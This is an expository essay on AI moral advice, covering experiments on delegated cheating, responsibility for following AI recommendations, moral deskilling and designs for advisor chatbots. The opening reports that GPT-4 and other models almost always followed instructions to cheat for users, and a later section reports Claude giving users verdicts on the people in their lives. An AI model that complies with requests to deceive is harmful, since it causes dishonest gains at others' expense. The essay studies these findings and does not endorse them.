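Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. It is hard to deny having asked for a lie after writing a rule to report a rolled one as a six, but easier after turning a dial towards profit, which leaves the method to the machine. The results were almost the same in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

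The figure for the dial probably understates how many people meant to be honest, because Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as a request to cheat. A participant who chose a middle setting may have wanted a compromise without thinking through what it meant for a die roll. But half of the people who chose training data picked examples with inflated numbers, and they are less likely to have misunderstood their choice.

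Instructions in ordinary language did not have the same effect as the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent, they described about a quarter of their instructions as requests for some cheating, and they did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than the human. About half of the humans who were asked to cheat fully refused, although they would have earned money by complying, and their refusals prevented a good deal of cheating in this experiment. GPT-4 almost always obeyed, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also far more compliant than people. These are older models, and newer ones may refuse more often.

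## Responsibility for acting on AI advice

A hospital manager has one intensive-care bed left, and a man and a woman both need it. An AI system that ranks patients recommends the man, and the manager gives him the bed. The woman dies on an ordinary ward. An inquiry later finds that the system had relied on the woman's week-old blood test, which made her look healthier than she was.

Someone who asks whether the manager is responsible for her death could mean any of four things:

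| | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | How responsible does the manager feel? | The manager's own experience |
| Attributed responsibility | How responsible do other people hold the manager? | The reactions of the family, colleagues and the public |
| Moral responsibility | How responsible is the manager? | What the manager did, knew and could have done |
| Legal liability | Who must pay compensation or face a penalty? | The law |

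The answers often differ. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels after killing a child through no fault of the driver's own. The manager may feel something similar even if nobody could have prevented the death, and the family may blame the manager for a software fault the manager could not have seen.

A court could also order the hospital to pay compensation although no individual behaved badly. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* distinguishes responsibility that a person deserves from liability that the law assigns because of its useful effects. The law on AI advice is still developing, and courts decide many claims case by case. They have not treated the use of AI as an excuse for lawyers, some of whom have had to pay fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for relying on AI-generated material, according to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment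 for Selfish Behavior?*

### Feeling responsible

Researchers can ask people how responsible they feel, but people may give the answer that makes them look good. Psychologists therefore also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing events by controlling one's own actions, usually through an effect called intentional binding. When people act voluntarily, the time between their action and its result seems shorter to them than when they are passive. In a study, someone might press a key and estimate how long the result took to appear. A longer estimate of the same interval suggests a weaker sense of agency.

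In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) built this measure into a battlefield task for 31 Belgian military cadets. The cadets saw a radar grid with 100 groups of allies and, in about two thirds of the rounds, one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die, but an attack could kill any allies nearby. Depending on the condition, the computer gave no help, gave information about the enemy and the risk to allies, or recommended a decision. The cadets then estimated the time between their action and its outcome, and separately rated how responsible they felt.

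The researchers predicted that people would feel less agency and responsibility as the computer did more. They drew on earlier work, including a 2012 flight simulation by Berberian and colleagues in which participants' sense of agency fell as automation increased. Other research suggested that a computer could help people with a pointing task without reducing their sense of control, as long as it did not help too much.

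The two measures can differ. A manager who clicks "confirm" may feel strongly that they assigned the bed but still regard the choice as the computer's. Another may feel they played only a minor part in the process yet accept full responsibility for the result.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. Their 274 participants watched videos from a self-flying delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

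Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others. How responsible participants felt did not differ significantly between those with two options and those with four or six. Participants with one option did not hold the AI's developer significantly more responsible than other participants did.

Even participants with only one option could reject it, but participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Doing so would not have solved the drone's problem, and Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice. They warn that designers might add pseudo-choices to make a person seem responsible. A hospital could do this by giving the manager a "decline" button but no other way to allocate the bed.

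In this experiment, the AI improved decisions only when it restricted people to one option, which left them almost nothing to decide. Those participants made the most accurate decisions, while participants left with two options were not significantly more accurate than those left with six. The benefit depended on the AI keeping the right action available whenever there was one, which the hospital's system did not do.

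### Being held responsible

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, by Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and Ivan Soraperra, examines how other people treat someone who has followed selfish advice. In the first part of the study, 60 people each chose between two ways of dividing 100 points, worth £4, with a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The selfish option gave the person all 100 points, and the prosocial option gave the person 60 and the charity 40. Before choosing, people read either no advice or advice for one of the options, written by GPT-4 or another person.

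A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They knew what the advice had recommended and who had written it, but did not read it. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. The researchers carried out some of these decisions with real money. Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the advisor on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the advisor's).

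For people who had chosen selfishly, the averages were as follows:

| Advice received | Points spent on punishment | Advisor's share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | – |
| Selfish, from an AI | 4.33 | 35.7 |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 | 37.8 |
| Prosocial, from an AI | 6.03 | 16.6 |
| Prosocial, from a person | 6.21 | 15.9 |

Selfish advice reduced the average fine by about a fifth, from roughly 65p to 52p. Ignoring prosocial advice made the fine larger, probably because the person appeared to have considered the generous option and rejected it.

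Part of the pattern may come from a general dislike of people who ignore advice. Evaluators spent 0.50 points more on punishing prosocial people who had ignored selfish advice than on punishing those who had followed prosocial advice. But they spent 1.78 points more on punishing selfish people who had ignored prosocial advice than on punishing those who had followed selfish advice, so this dislike cannot explain the whole pattern.

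When a decision-maker followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to the advisor if it was a human than if it was an AI, but they punished the decision-maker equally in both cases. The researchers call this a gap between perception and behaviour, and suggest that evaluators may have been unwilling to pay for more punishment or may have thought only about the person they could punish.

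Evaluators could have punished in proportion to responsibility, with an effect too small for the study to detect, so the results don't require a special explanation. When people ignored prosocial human advice, the advisor's share of responsibility was about 22 points lower and punishment was 1.86 points higher than when they followed selfish human advice. At that rate, the two-point difference in responsibility between human and AI advisors should change punishment by only about 0.17 points. The experiment's 95% confidence interval allows for up to 0.30 points more punishment after selfish AI advice, so it doesn't rule out a change of that size.

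This suggests that people would judge the manager somewhat leniently because the system recommended the man, and about as leniently as if a colleague had recommended him. But the evaluators were judging strangers who had kept a few pounds from a charity. A grieving family has much more reason to blame somebody, and the hospital's advice turned out to contain an error.

### When following advice is an excuse

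Leniency doesn't show that the manager deserves less blame. Philosophers usually require two things for moral responsibility, control over what one does and knowledge of what one is doing. Faas and colleagues apply both to people who oversee AI. The overseer must have helped to cause the harm, and must have understood why it was about to happen and how to prevent it. The manager caused the woman to lose the bed but did not know about the old blood test. The manager's defence could run like this:

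1. The system seemed reliable.
2. There was too little time to reach a better judgment without it.
3. Checking the recommendation was not feasible.
4. People are not to blame for mistakes they could not reasonably have avoided.
5. So the manager is not to blame for following the recommendation.

How much the system's apparent reliability excuses the manager depends on the manager's evidence for it. Suppose the system has advised on 200 cases without a known mistake. If 1% of patients have an outdated test on file, only about two of those cases show how it handles one. Mistakes are also hard to notice, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the other patient had received the bed.

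*Diffused responsibility* describes a harder case, in which a clinician disagrees with an AI's recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right before. A good record can justify deferring. But if the clinician disagrees because of information the system may not have, such as the patient's unusual frailty, the record is less relevant.

A system that is reliable about facts is not necessarily reliable about values. It may predict survival well, but somebody had to decide whether it should favour the patient who is more likely to survive, the sicker one, or the one with more years left to live. If the manager knows that the ranking contains such a choice, good forecasts don't justify accepting the ranking without thought.

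The woman's condition may have left only minutes to decide, but the manager had months beforehand to learn how the system worked. If the manager chose to rely on it without asking what data it used, the lack of time that night does not excuse that earlier choice. Similarly, someone who chooses to drive while exhausted and causes an accident is still to blame, even if they were too tired to brake.

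This reply applies only if the earlier choice was careless and its risks were foreseeable. If the manager had asked how the system performed in tests, completed the training and arranged for a doctor to be on call, then choosing to rely on the system was reasonable, and the excuse still holds even though the manager chose it.

**Checking was not feasible.** This premise is true only if the manager could not have made even the quick checks that a careful person would make. Reworking the whole ranking might take an hour, but looking at the date of a blood test takes seconds. A manager who can't check may still be able to choose a less risky course, such as keeping both patients under observation for ten minutes while a doctor looks at them.

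If all the premises are true, the manager has a good excuse for the mistake but still has a duty to tell the family what happened, report the fault and stop relying on the system for similar patients until it is fixed.

Advice can also make users more responsible for their decisions, because it can point out facts they had overlooked. If the system had warned that the woman's test was a week old, the manager could not have pleaded ignorance.

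### Advice as cover

The excuse is weaker for someone who wanted the advice as protection. Suppose the man is related to a hospital donor, and the manager has already decided to give him the bed but consults the system so that the records will show a recommendation. If the manager would have given the man the bed even if the system had recommended the woman, the recommendation did not cause the decision and can't excuse it.

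A different manager might feel torn and give in to the donor only after the system approves. In that case the advice affects the decision, much as advice to lie made participants in the die-rolling experiment more dishonest. But if the manager kept rewording the request until the system approved, seeking permission was part of the wrongdoing, and the manager had evidence that the approval depended on the wording.

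The leniency that Leib, Köbis and Soraperra found may not extend to people who seek out advice. Their decision-makers received advice at random, so evaluators had no reason to suspect them of using it to avoid blame. Uszkai, Voinea and Gibea (2021), in *Responsibility Attribution Problems in Companies*, argue that managers should not use artificial moral advisors to offload responsibility for business decisions. They believe companies still need human ethics officers and consultants.

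### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems somebody should be responsible, although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. One could arise if the manager has a good excuse, the developers tested the system carefully and could not have foreseen the mistake, and the hospital's directors followed expert advice when they bought the system.

Responsibility gaps are best known from debates about autonomous weapons. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* uses a scenario based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A general sends an AI-controlled aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the aircraft bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The general did not order the massacre, and no pilot chose to carry it out.

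AI advice is less likely than an autonomous system to leave a gap in responsibility, because a person still makes the decision. The manager could have refused the recommendation, whereas the general's aircraft acted without human approval. A gap can reappear if the person's role becomes a formality, as it did for the drone overseers, who had only one option.

Some philosophers would fill the gap by holding the AI responsible. A test derived from Aristotle requires a responsible agent to start the action itself, act without coercion, understand the circumstances and deliberate about what to do. A system that ranks patients probably doesn't understand what losing the bed means for the woman, and it probably deliberates at most in a loose sense. Blaming it would also achieve little, since it can't make amends or compensate anyone.

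*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* disputes the idea that AI's autonomy creates an unprecedented problem. It attributes ethical failures involving AI to human design choices and to how organisations arrange accountability. For example, somebody decided that the hospital's system would accept test results without checking their dates. The paper does grant that opaque systems and limited control make it harder to assign responsibility.

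That concession matters because many small, reasonable decisions can combine to cause a harm that no one could have foreseen. Someone who argues that responsibility gaps exist can accept that humans made all the decisions and still deny that any of them is to blame. But then the death may be a tragic accident, of a kind that also happened before AI, and wanting to find a culprit doesn't prove that there is one. The law can still close the legal gap by making the hospital or the developer liable in advance, whoever is at fault. This ensures that the family receives compensation, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame.

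### Moral buffering

Moral buffering happens when a machine between a person and a harm makes the person feel less involved in it. This can happen even when the person is clearly morally responsible. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, who studied delegated cheating, compares shoplifting in person with sending a drone into the shop to fetch the item, which is the same theft but feels different.

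*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI. Those who involved the AI transferred less. People with prosocial preferences were more likely to involve it than selfish people, so the lower transfers don't seem to have come from selfish people choosing the AI more often. Those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it. This fits moral buffering, but people may have called the AI responsible afterwards to justify using it.

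*It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out that an AI does not suffer the consequences a wrongly accused person would, which makes it a convenient target for blame. Seeing the AI as an agent may make people blame it more. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, cite research in which people who saw an AI as more of an agent felt less agency themselves, even when they had as much control as before.

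Receiving advice from an AI seems to reduce people's sense of responsibility only a little. In the 2025 drone experiment by Salatino and colleagues, officers and cadets still felt largely responsible when an AI advised them. Delegating a decision to an AI removes people further from the act than taking its advice does, so studies of delegation may overstate how much advice reduces felt responsibility.

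Some emotional distance from a decision may be useful. A hospital manager who felt guilty about every patient without a bed might decide badly or leave the job. Distance becomes a moral problem when it makes people less careful or more willing to do wrong. Researchers can't detect this from ratings of felt responsibility alone, so they also need to record whether people check the AI's advice less or behave worse.

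### The moral crumple zone

Moral buffering makes people feel less responsible than they are, but others may also blame them more than they deserve. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a person working with an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator is blamed, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

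One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room showed a crucial water level only indirectly, and the reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. But plant managers had ignored recurring problems with the filter whose blockage set off the accident.

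Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but it is hard to decide how much blame would have been fair. Without some way to decide, anyone who works with a machine could claim to be its crumple zone. One way is to imagine other competent people in the same position. If nine out of ten managers who saw the same screen would have given the man the bed, the screen and the procedures probably explain more of the decision than this manager's character does. But this test can mislead if managers everywhere habitually skip an easy check.

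Hospitals might also have a reason to make one person responsible for every bed. If everyone shares responsibility, each person may assume that someone else is checking. Making one person responsible can work if that person has the time, information and authority to catch mistakes. Otherwise, they take the blame for failures they could not prevent, and the hospital has less reason to fix the system.

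The punishment experiment gives little evidence that people create a crumple zone specifically for those who follow AI advice. Evaluators held people more responsible for following an AI than for following a human, but by only two points out of 100. Elish's examples involve complex failures reported in the press, where the public may know a lot about the operator and almost nothing about the system's designers.

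The manager could feel detached from the decision because the system made the ranking, and then take all the blame because their name is on the form.

### Who created the pressure

Each kind of pressure on the manager affects responsibility differently. High stakes call for more care, so a check that would be excessive for a meeting-room booking may be essential for an intensive-care bed. Uncertainty can excuse a wrong guess, but it also gives the manager a reason to ask for help. Temptation excuses very little, because the manager can resist the donor's influence without knowing anything more about the patients. Lack of time is the best excuse, because it can make adequate checks impossible.

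A lack of time can also make somebody else responsible, depending on what caused it. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. A nuclear missile typically reaches its target less than 30 minutes after launch, so time is inherently scarce for officers assessing a warning, whatever their superiors want. Scarcity is induced when superiors expect people to keep up with a machine.

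Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI to list bombing targets in Gaza. Unnamed sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that superiors judged reviewers by how many targets they produced, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each. If these accounts are accurate, commanders share responsibility for mistakes that a longer review would have caught. The reviewers may also be responsible, especially if they knew how often the system was wrong.

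A hospital could create the same shortage of time by buying a ranking system and then cutting the night staff who reviewed patients. If the directors allow two minutes per decision and a proper check takes ten, they have effectively decided that nobody will check properly. The manager may then have an excuse for missing the old blood test, while the directors are to blame for a risk they could have foreseen. If the woman's sudden decline caused the hurry, the directors did not create the deadline, but they are still responsible for choosing a suitable system and preparing the staff for emergencies.

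Organisations can also pressure people through how they assign blame. Amoroso and colleagues note that someone who overrides an AI can expect personal blame if the decision goes wrong, whereas someone who follows it can blame the AI. Suppose a manager would face 10 units of blame for wrongly overriding the system but only 5 for wrongly following it. If the manager thinks the system has a 40% chance of being right, the expected blame is 0.6 × 5 = 3 units for following it and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for overriding it, so the manager can expect less blame for following the recommendation even though it is probably wrong.

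Giving in to this incentive would still be wrong, because the manager would be putting their career ahead of a patient. But the directors could have removed the incentive by judging both choices on whether the manager had good reasons at the time. If they penalise only failed overrides, they share the blame when their staff stop overriding the system.

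## Whether reliance weakens moral skill

Each time the hospital manager accepts the system's ranking without thinking it through, the manager loses a chance to practise deciding who needs a bed most. After a few hundred such nights, the manager may be worse at deciding and less able to tell when the system is wrong. People who regularly ask chatbots what they ought to do could lose skill at moral decisions in the same way.

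The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for the loss of the capacity for moral judgment through lack of practice. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) applies the idea to soldiers who supervise automated weapons. Vallor's 2015 version of the argument also covers robots that look after patients, as *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains.

### From lost practice to lost skill

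Applied to AI advice, the argument runs like this:

1. Judging well what to do is a skill.
2. People acquire and keep this skill by practising it.
3. Relying on AI advice takes away some of that practice.
4. Nothing replaces the lost practice.
5. So the skill declines.

Moral skill consists of noticing what matters, weighing it, deciding and acting. The son in the care-home case has to notice that his father goes quiet whenever the subject comes up. He has to weigh his father's safety against his father's wish to stay at home and his own need to earn a living. Then he must choose an option without being sure of it, and tell his father honestly but kindly.

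Vallor considers moral skill necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since a swindler may be excellent at noticing what other people feel. A kind person who lacks the skill will often do harm while trying to help, so good intentions do not protect against deskilling.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars, their example, may not matter to people who have GPS. But moral judgment is plainly a skill people need for judging and acting by their own values. Vallor adds that nobody can competently overrule a machine's decisions without having practised making similar ones. Vallor also thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, as craftsmanship is, even if machines could produce equally good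 results.

### Whether moral judgment fades without practice

Stichter's *Virtue as a Skill* examines an ancient comparison between the moral knowledge of a virtuous person and the practical knowledge of an expert. The comparison is weakest on feedback. According to Vallor, experts learn by repeating an activity, seeing how it turns out and taking correction from people who are already good at it. But a son who decides against keeping his father at home will never find out how his father would have done there. If people get so little feedback on moral decisions, practice may improve moral judgment less than it improves chess, where players find out whether they won. People may then lose less by giving up some of that practice.

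Moral judgment may also fade more slowly than a manual skill because people use it every day. If someone makes 20 small moral decisions a day, such as whether to point out a colleague's mistake, and asks a chatbot about one a week, they still make the other 139 alone. But the one they ask about is probably the hardest, so they may get little practice at making hard decisions themselves.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that moral skill carries over from one part of life to another. Vallor's example of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who tried to stop the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968 by landing between the soldiers and fleeing civilians. Hovd points out that Thompson's family valued integrity and denounced racism, and that he had been a scout and active in his church. If this upbringing prepared him for My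 Lai, soldiers with little experience of combat may still judge well. One life story can't show how much each influence contributed, but the same argument applies to chatbot users, who can practise moral judgement in many other parts of their lives.

If skill carries over from one setting to another, however, its loss may too. Yang's *Against Moral Deference* discusses a worry raised by Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman about practical wisdom, or phronesis, Aristotle's term for the ability to judge well what a particular situation calls for. They argue that people develop it partly through ordinary decisions at work, such as whom to hire or whether to approve a loan. As AI takes over these decisions, people may become worse at judging private matters as well. They accept that AI's decisions may be fairer than human ones. They don't conclude that people must keep making the decisions, but they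 want society to weigh the lost practice against any gain in fairness.

### Whether advice takes practice away

A system that decides for someone takes away more practice than one that gives advice. The son still has to notice that he faces a moral question, describe it to the chatbot and carry out whatever he decides. If the chatbot's answer includes a consideration he had missed and he weighs it against the others, he may get more practice than he would alone, but he gets much less if he reads only the recommendation.

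In the laptop experiment by Landes and colleagues, adding reasons to a recommendation had no detectable effect, which suggests that many users do little to weigh the advice. But the experiment tested people in a single session and did not measure their moral skill.

People have always taken moral advice from priests, friends and books, and Landes and colleagues accept that such advice has a place in moral life. If advice alone caused deskilling, these older sources should have caused it too. AI could still have a larger effect because people can use it for more of their decisions. A chatbot will discuss a person's exact situation at any hour, whereas a friend may be asleep, tire of the subject or ask an awkward question in return, and a book doesn't cover the reader's particular case. People who turn to friends and books therefore still have to do some of the moral reasoning themselves.

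Asking another person for moral advice also gives that person practice. If the son asks his sister, she has to think about what the two of them owe their father, but she may never consider the question if he asks a chatbot instead.

### How technology could improve moral skill

For Vallor, whether a technology causes deskilling depends on how people use it. Computers, for example, freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them more demanding work. Moral upskilling is an improvement in moral skill that technology helps bring about.

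*Rituals and Machines* describes how care robots could either support or weaken nurses' moral skill. A robot that takes over exhausting tasks could leave a nurse with more energy for talking to patients and comforting them, which is how nurses learn to care well. A robot that also took over the conversation would remove that practice.

Vallor suggests that soldiers use AI that points out morally important features of the battlefield or gives feedback on how well their decisions fit standards such as honour and restraint. Vallor would reserve automated decisions for situations where people consistently make grave mistakes. Vallor thinks that textbooks cannot replace real practice and that simulations probably lack the moral weight of real situations. Yang also argues that artificial moral agents could help people cultivate practical wisdom, provided the right accountability structure is in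 place.

When AI takes over some moral decisions, the attention this frees will not necessarily go to harder ones. A hospital could use the time its ranking system saves to let managers discuss difficult cases with doctors, or it could cut the managers' hours. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) warns that although automation has historically led to new and richer kinds of work eventually, technical, political and economic conditions may disrupt this pattern. *Rituals and Machines* adds that treating deskilling as a personal choice risks blaming individuals for conditions they do not control.

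### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and doubting it

Charles Ess distinguishes deskilling from "no-skilling", in which people never get the opportunity to acquire a skill. A person can also keep a skill but lose confidence in it. These harms are likely to affect different people:

| Harm | Example | Who is probably most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the skill | A manager who used to allocate beds well gets worse after years of accepting rankings. | Experienced people whose work used to require frequent moral judgment |
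| Never acquiring it | A trainee who has always had a ranking never learns to compare patients. | Young people and newcomers to a profession |
| Losing confidence in it | A manager would still choose well but no longer dares to choose without the system. | People who are distressed, isolated or already unsure of themselves |

Beginners have no earlier performance to compare themselves with, so nobody may notice what they have failed to learn. Lost confidence should be easier to restore than lost skill, but it can turn into lost skill if the person stops making decisions. Losing confidence isn't always harmful, because someone who feels 90% sure of judgments that are right 60% of the time ought to be less confident.

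### What chatbot conversations show

None of the studies cited here measured people's unaided moral judgment before and after months of AI use. The two-week follow-up by Lyu and colleagues came closest, but participants used the chatbot for only one session, and the researchers measured which moral outlook participants favoured, not how well they reasoned. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* poses the effect of "moral automation" on moral skill as a research question.

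Records of real conversations show that some people hand moral judgments to AI, but not whether this affects their moral skill. Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and other institutions, used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They rated how far users delegated moral judgments to it. A moderate rating meant that the user regularly treated Claude as the judge of right and wrong. A severe rating meant that the user systematically outsourced moral judgment, for example by saying they trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations received a severe rating.

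The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Nearly all the users asked for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few pushed back against the answers. Claude most often judged people in the user's life, for instance by calling a partner manipulative. Some users in the wider study also sent messages to partners or relatives exactly as Claude had written them.

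Claude models also produced the ratings, which are only roughly accurate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so random ratings would come that close 62.5% of the time if all four were equally common.

The larger limitation is that each record covers a single conversation. Someone who asks for a verdict once may have made every other decision that week alone. People may also ask because they already judge poorly or lack confidence, in which case the chatbot did not cause the weakness. Sharma and colleagues say that they study outcomes rather than capacities.

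Some of the conversations suggest lost confidence. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later said they regretted it and should have listened to their intuition. They still had their own judgment but had overridden it. People who had lost their moral skill might never notice that the advice was bad, so they would not be among the users who expressed regret.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

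Medical studies have measured unaided skill after AI use, though the skill was spotting bowel growths during a colonoscopy. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors detect these growths, then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives the drop a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

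Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this result as tentative because a before-and-after comparison can reflect other changes that happened at the same time. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than losing ability. Scientific American reports that the researchers who ran the study think continuous exposure to AI can make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

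A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
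| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from its starting point after the AI was gone.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have kept their skill because they never relied on the AI, which had not helped them. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall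 from 28.3% to about 23%.

There is some evidence of upskilling among learners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

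These findings may not carry over to moral judgment. A growth is either there or not, and the AI only has to mark a spot on a screen. Open-ended diagnosis is a closer comparison because doctors must decide what matters in a patient's story and weigh several explanations. In a trial that Sánchez describes, access to GPT-4 did not improve doctors' scores on such diagnoses (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. If AI affects performance differently in the two tasks, it may also affect skills differently.

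### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers could randomly assign people to one of three groups for six months. One group would use a chatbot that recommends answers to moral questions. Another would use a chatbot that asks questions and raises considerations but never recommends an answer. The third would agree not to use AI for moral questions.

All participants would judge unfamiliar cases without help at the start, at the end of the six months while they still had their chatbot, and two months after losing it. If their performance dropped at six months but later recovered, they had probably stopped making an effort when they expected help. A lasting drop would be better evidence of lost skill.

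The cases should test each part of the skill. Researchers could test noticing by burying an important detail in a long description, such as a father's passing remark that he is afraid of dying among strangers. Participants would say what mattered, what they would do and why. They would have plenty of time for some cases and only 90 seconds for others, because people in a hurry often have to rely on their own judgment instead of consulting a chatbot. Researchers could test acting by paying participants slightly too much and seeing who reports the mistake.

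Raters who did not know each participant's group would count the relevant details the participant noticed and assess how carefully the participant weighed them. The raters should hold different moral views, so that the scoring is not biased toward one outlook. Verdicts alone would be a poor measure, because two people can reach the same verdict when only one has thought about it, and someone can adopt a chatbot's outlook while reasoning as well as before.

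Participants would also report their confidence and could ask for help on some additional cases. If they reasoned as well as before but became less confident and asked for help more often, they would have lost confidence rather than skill. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with beginners, such as student nurses, to find out whether AI stops people from acquiring the skill. Beginners who use AI can improve over six months and still learn less than they would have without it.

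The researchers would need about 390 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The hardest part would be getting participants to follow their instructions. If 80% of the people assigned to the recommending chatbot used it, but 30% of those assigned to avoid AI used a similar one anyway, the average difference would shrink by half and each group would need about 1,570 people. Six months might also be too short to detect the decline of a skill that adults have built up over decades.

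## Designing AI systems that give moral advice

A chatbot that recommends an answer leaves its user less to work out than one that asks questions, so an advisor's design affects how much time the user needs and can affect the user's moral skill. Philosophers have proposed several designs for artificial moral advisors, and developers could build most of them by giving an ordinary chatbot suitable instructions.

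### An advisor that applies the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe software that works out what a person's own principles require:

1. The user states their values, or answers questions about what they consider right, and the software derives rules from the answers.
2. The software gathers the facts that matter under those rules.
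3. It ranks the user's options by how well each one fits.
4. The user accepts or rejects the advice.

Experts would add filters to stop the software from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. Users who did not want to specify every principle could choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts had set up.

One argument for this design, from Giubilini and Savulescu, is that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or attention, especially in emergencies. Someone who cares about animal welfare can't research every box of eggs in a supermarket, but software could do it in seconds.

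The design suits the egg buyer because they already know what they value and lack only the facts. In the care-home case, the son's values conflict, so the ranking depends on how much weight he gave each one. He may have chosen those weights months ago, when his father was healthier, and he is unlikely to reconsider them when he has to answer quickly.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2020) object that this design makes users too passive. Users don't need to understand how their values lead to the advice, so they might decide no better than before if the software stopped working. The design also gives them little reason to question the values they entered.

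Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer was that surprising advice would make people think again. If the software advised a utilitarian to give away half their income, they might give a third instead, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much. But reconsidering takes time, so it offers little protection in an emergency.

People also don't always want an advisor that shares their values to act for them. Park and colleagues built all three of their advisors from each participant's own values. When asked which they would use for new tasks, participants chose no advisor in 12% of cases if they would only consult it, and in 38% if it would act on their behalf.

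### An advisor that asks questions

Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic advisor, which questions users instead of recommending an option. The user gives an answer first, the advisor tests it, and the user makes the final decision. The advisor might ask what a word means, point out that two claims contradict each other, or warn that the user has slept too little to decide well. If the son wrote that he had a duty to keep his father at home, it might ask whether his sister has the same duty. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, likewise argues that AI should strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves instead of directly influencing what they do.

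*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) defends the Socratic design by distinguishing two ways of learning. A person can learn that it is raining by being told, or by seeing the rain when someone points to the window. An "authority machine" tells users what is right and encourages them to take its word, while an "inspiration machine" points them towards considerations they can assess for themselves.

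Phrasing advice as a question does not guarantee that users will assess it for themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai note that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can convey a verdict, while a plain statement can prompt someone to think. It matters whether the user examines the output, and a designer only partly controls that. Users may defer to a machine they regard as an authority and will ignore one they think is guessing.

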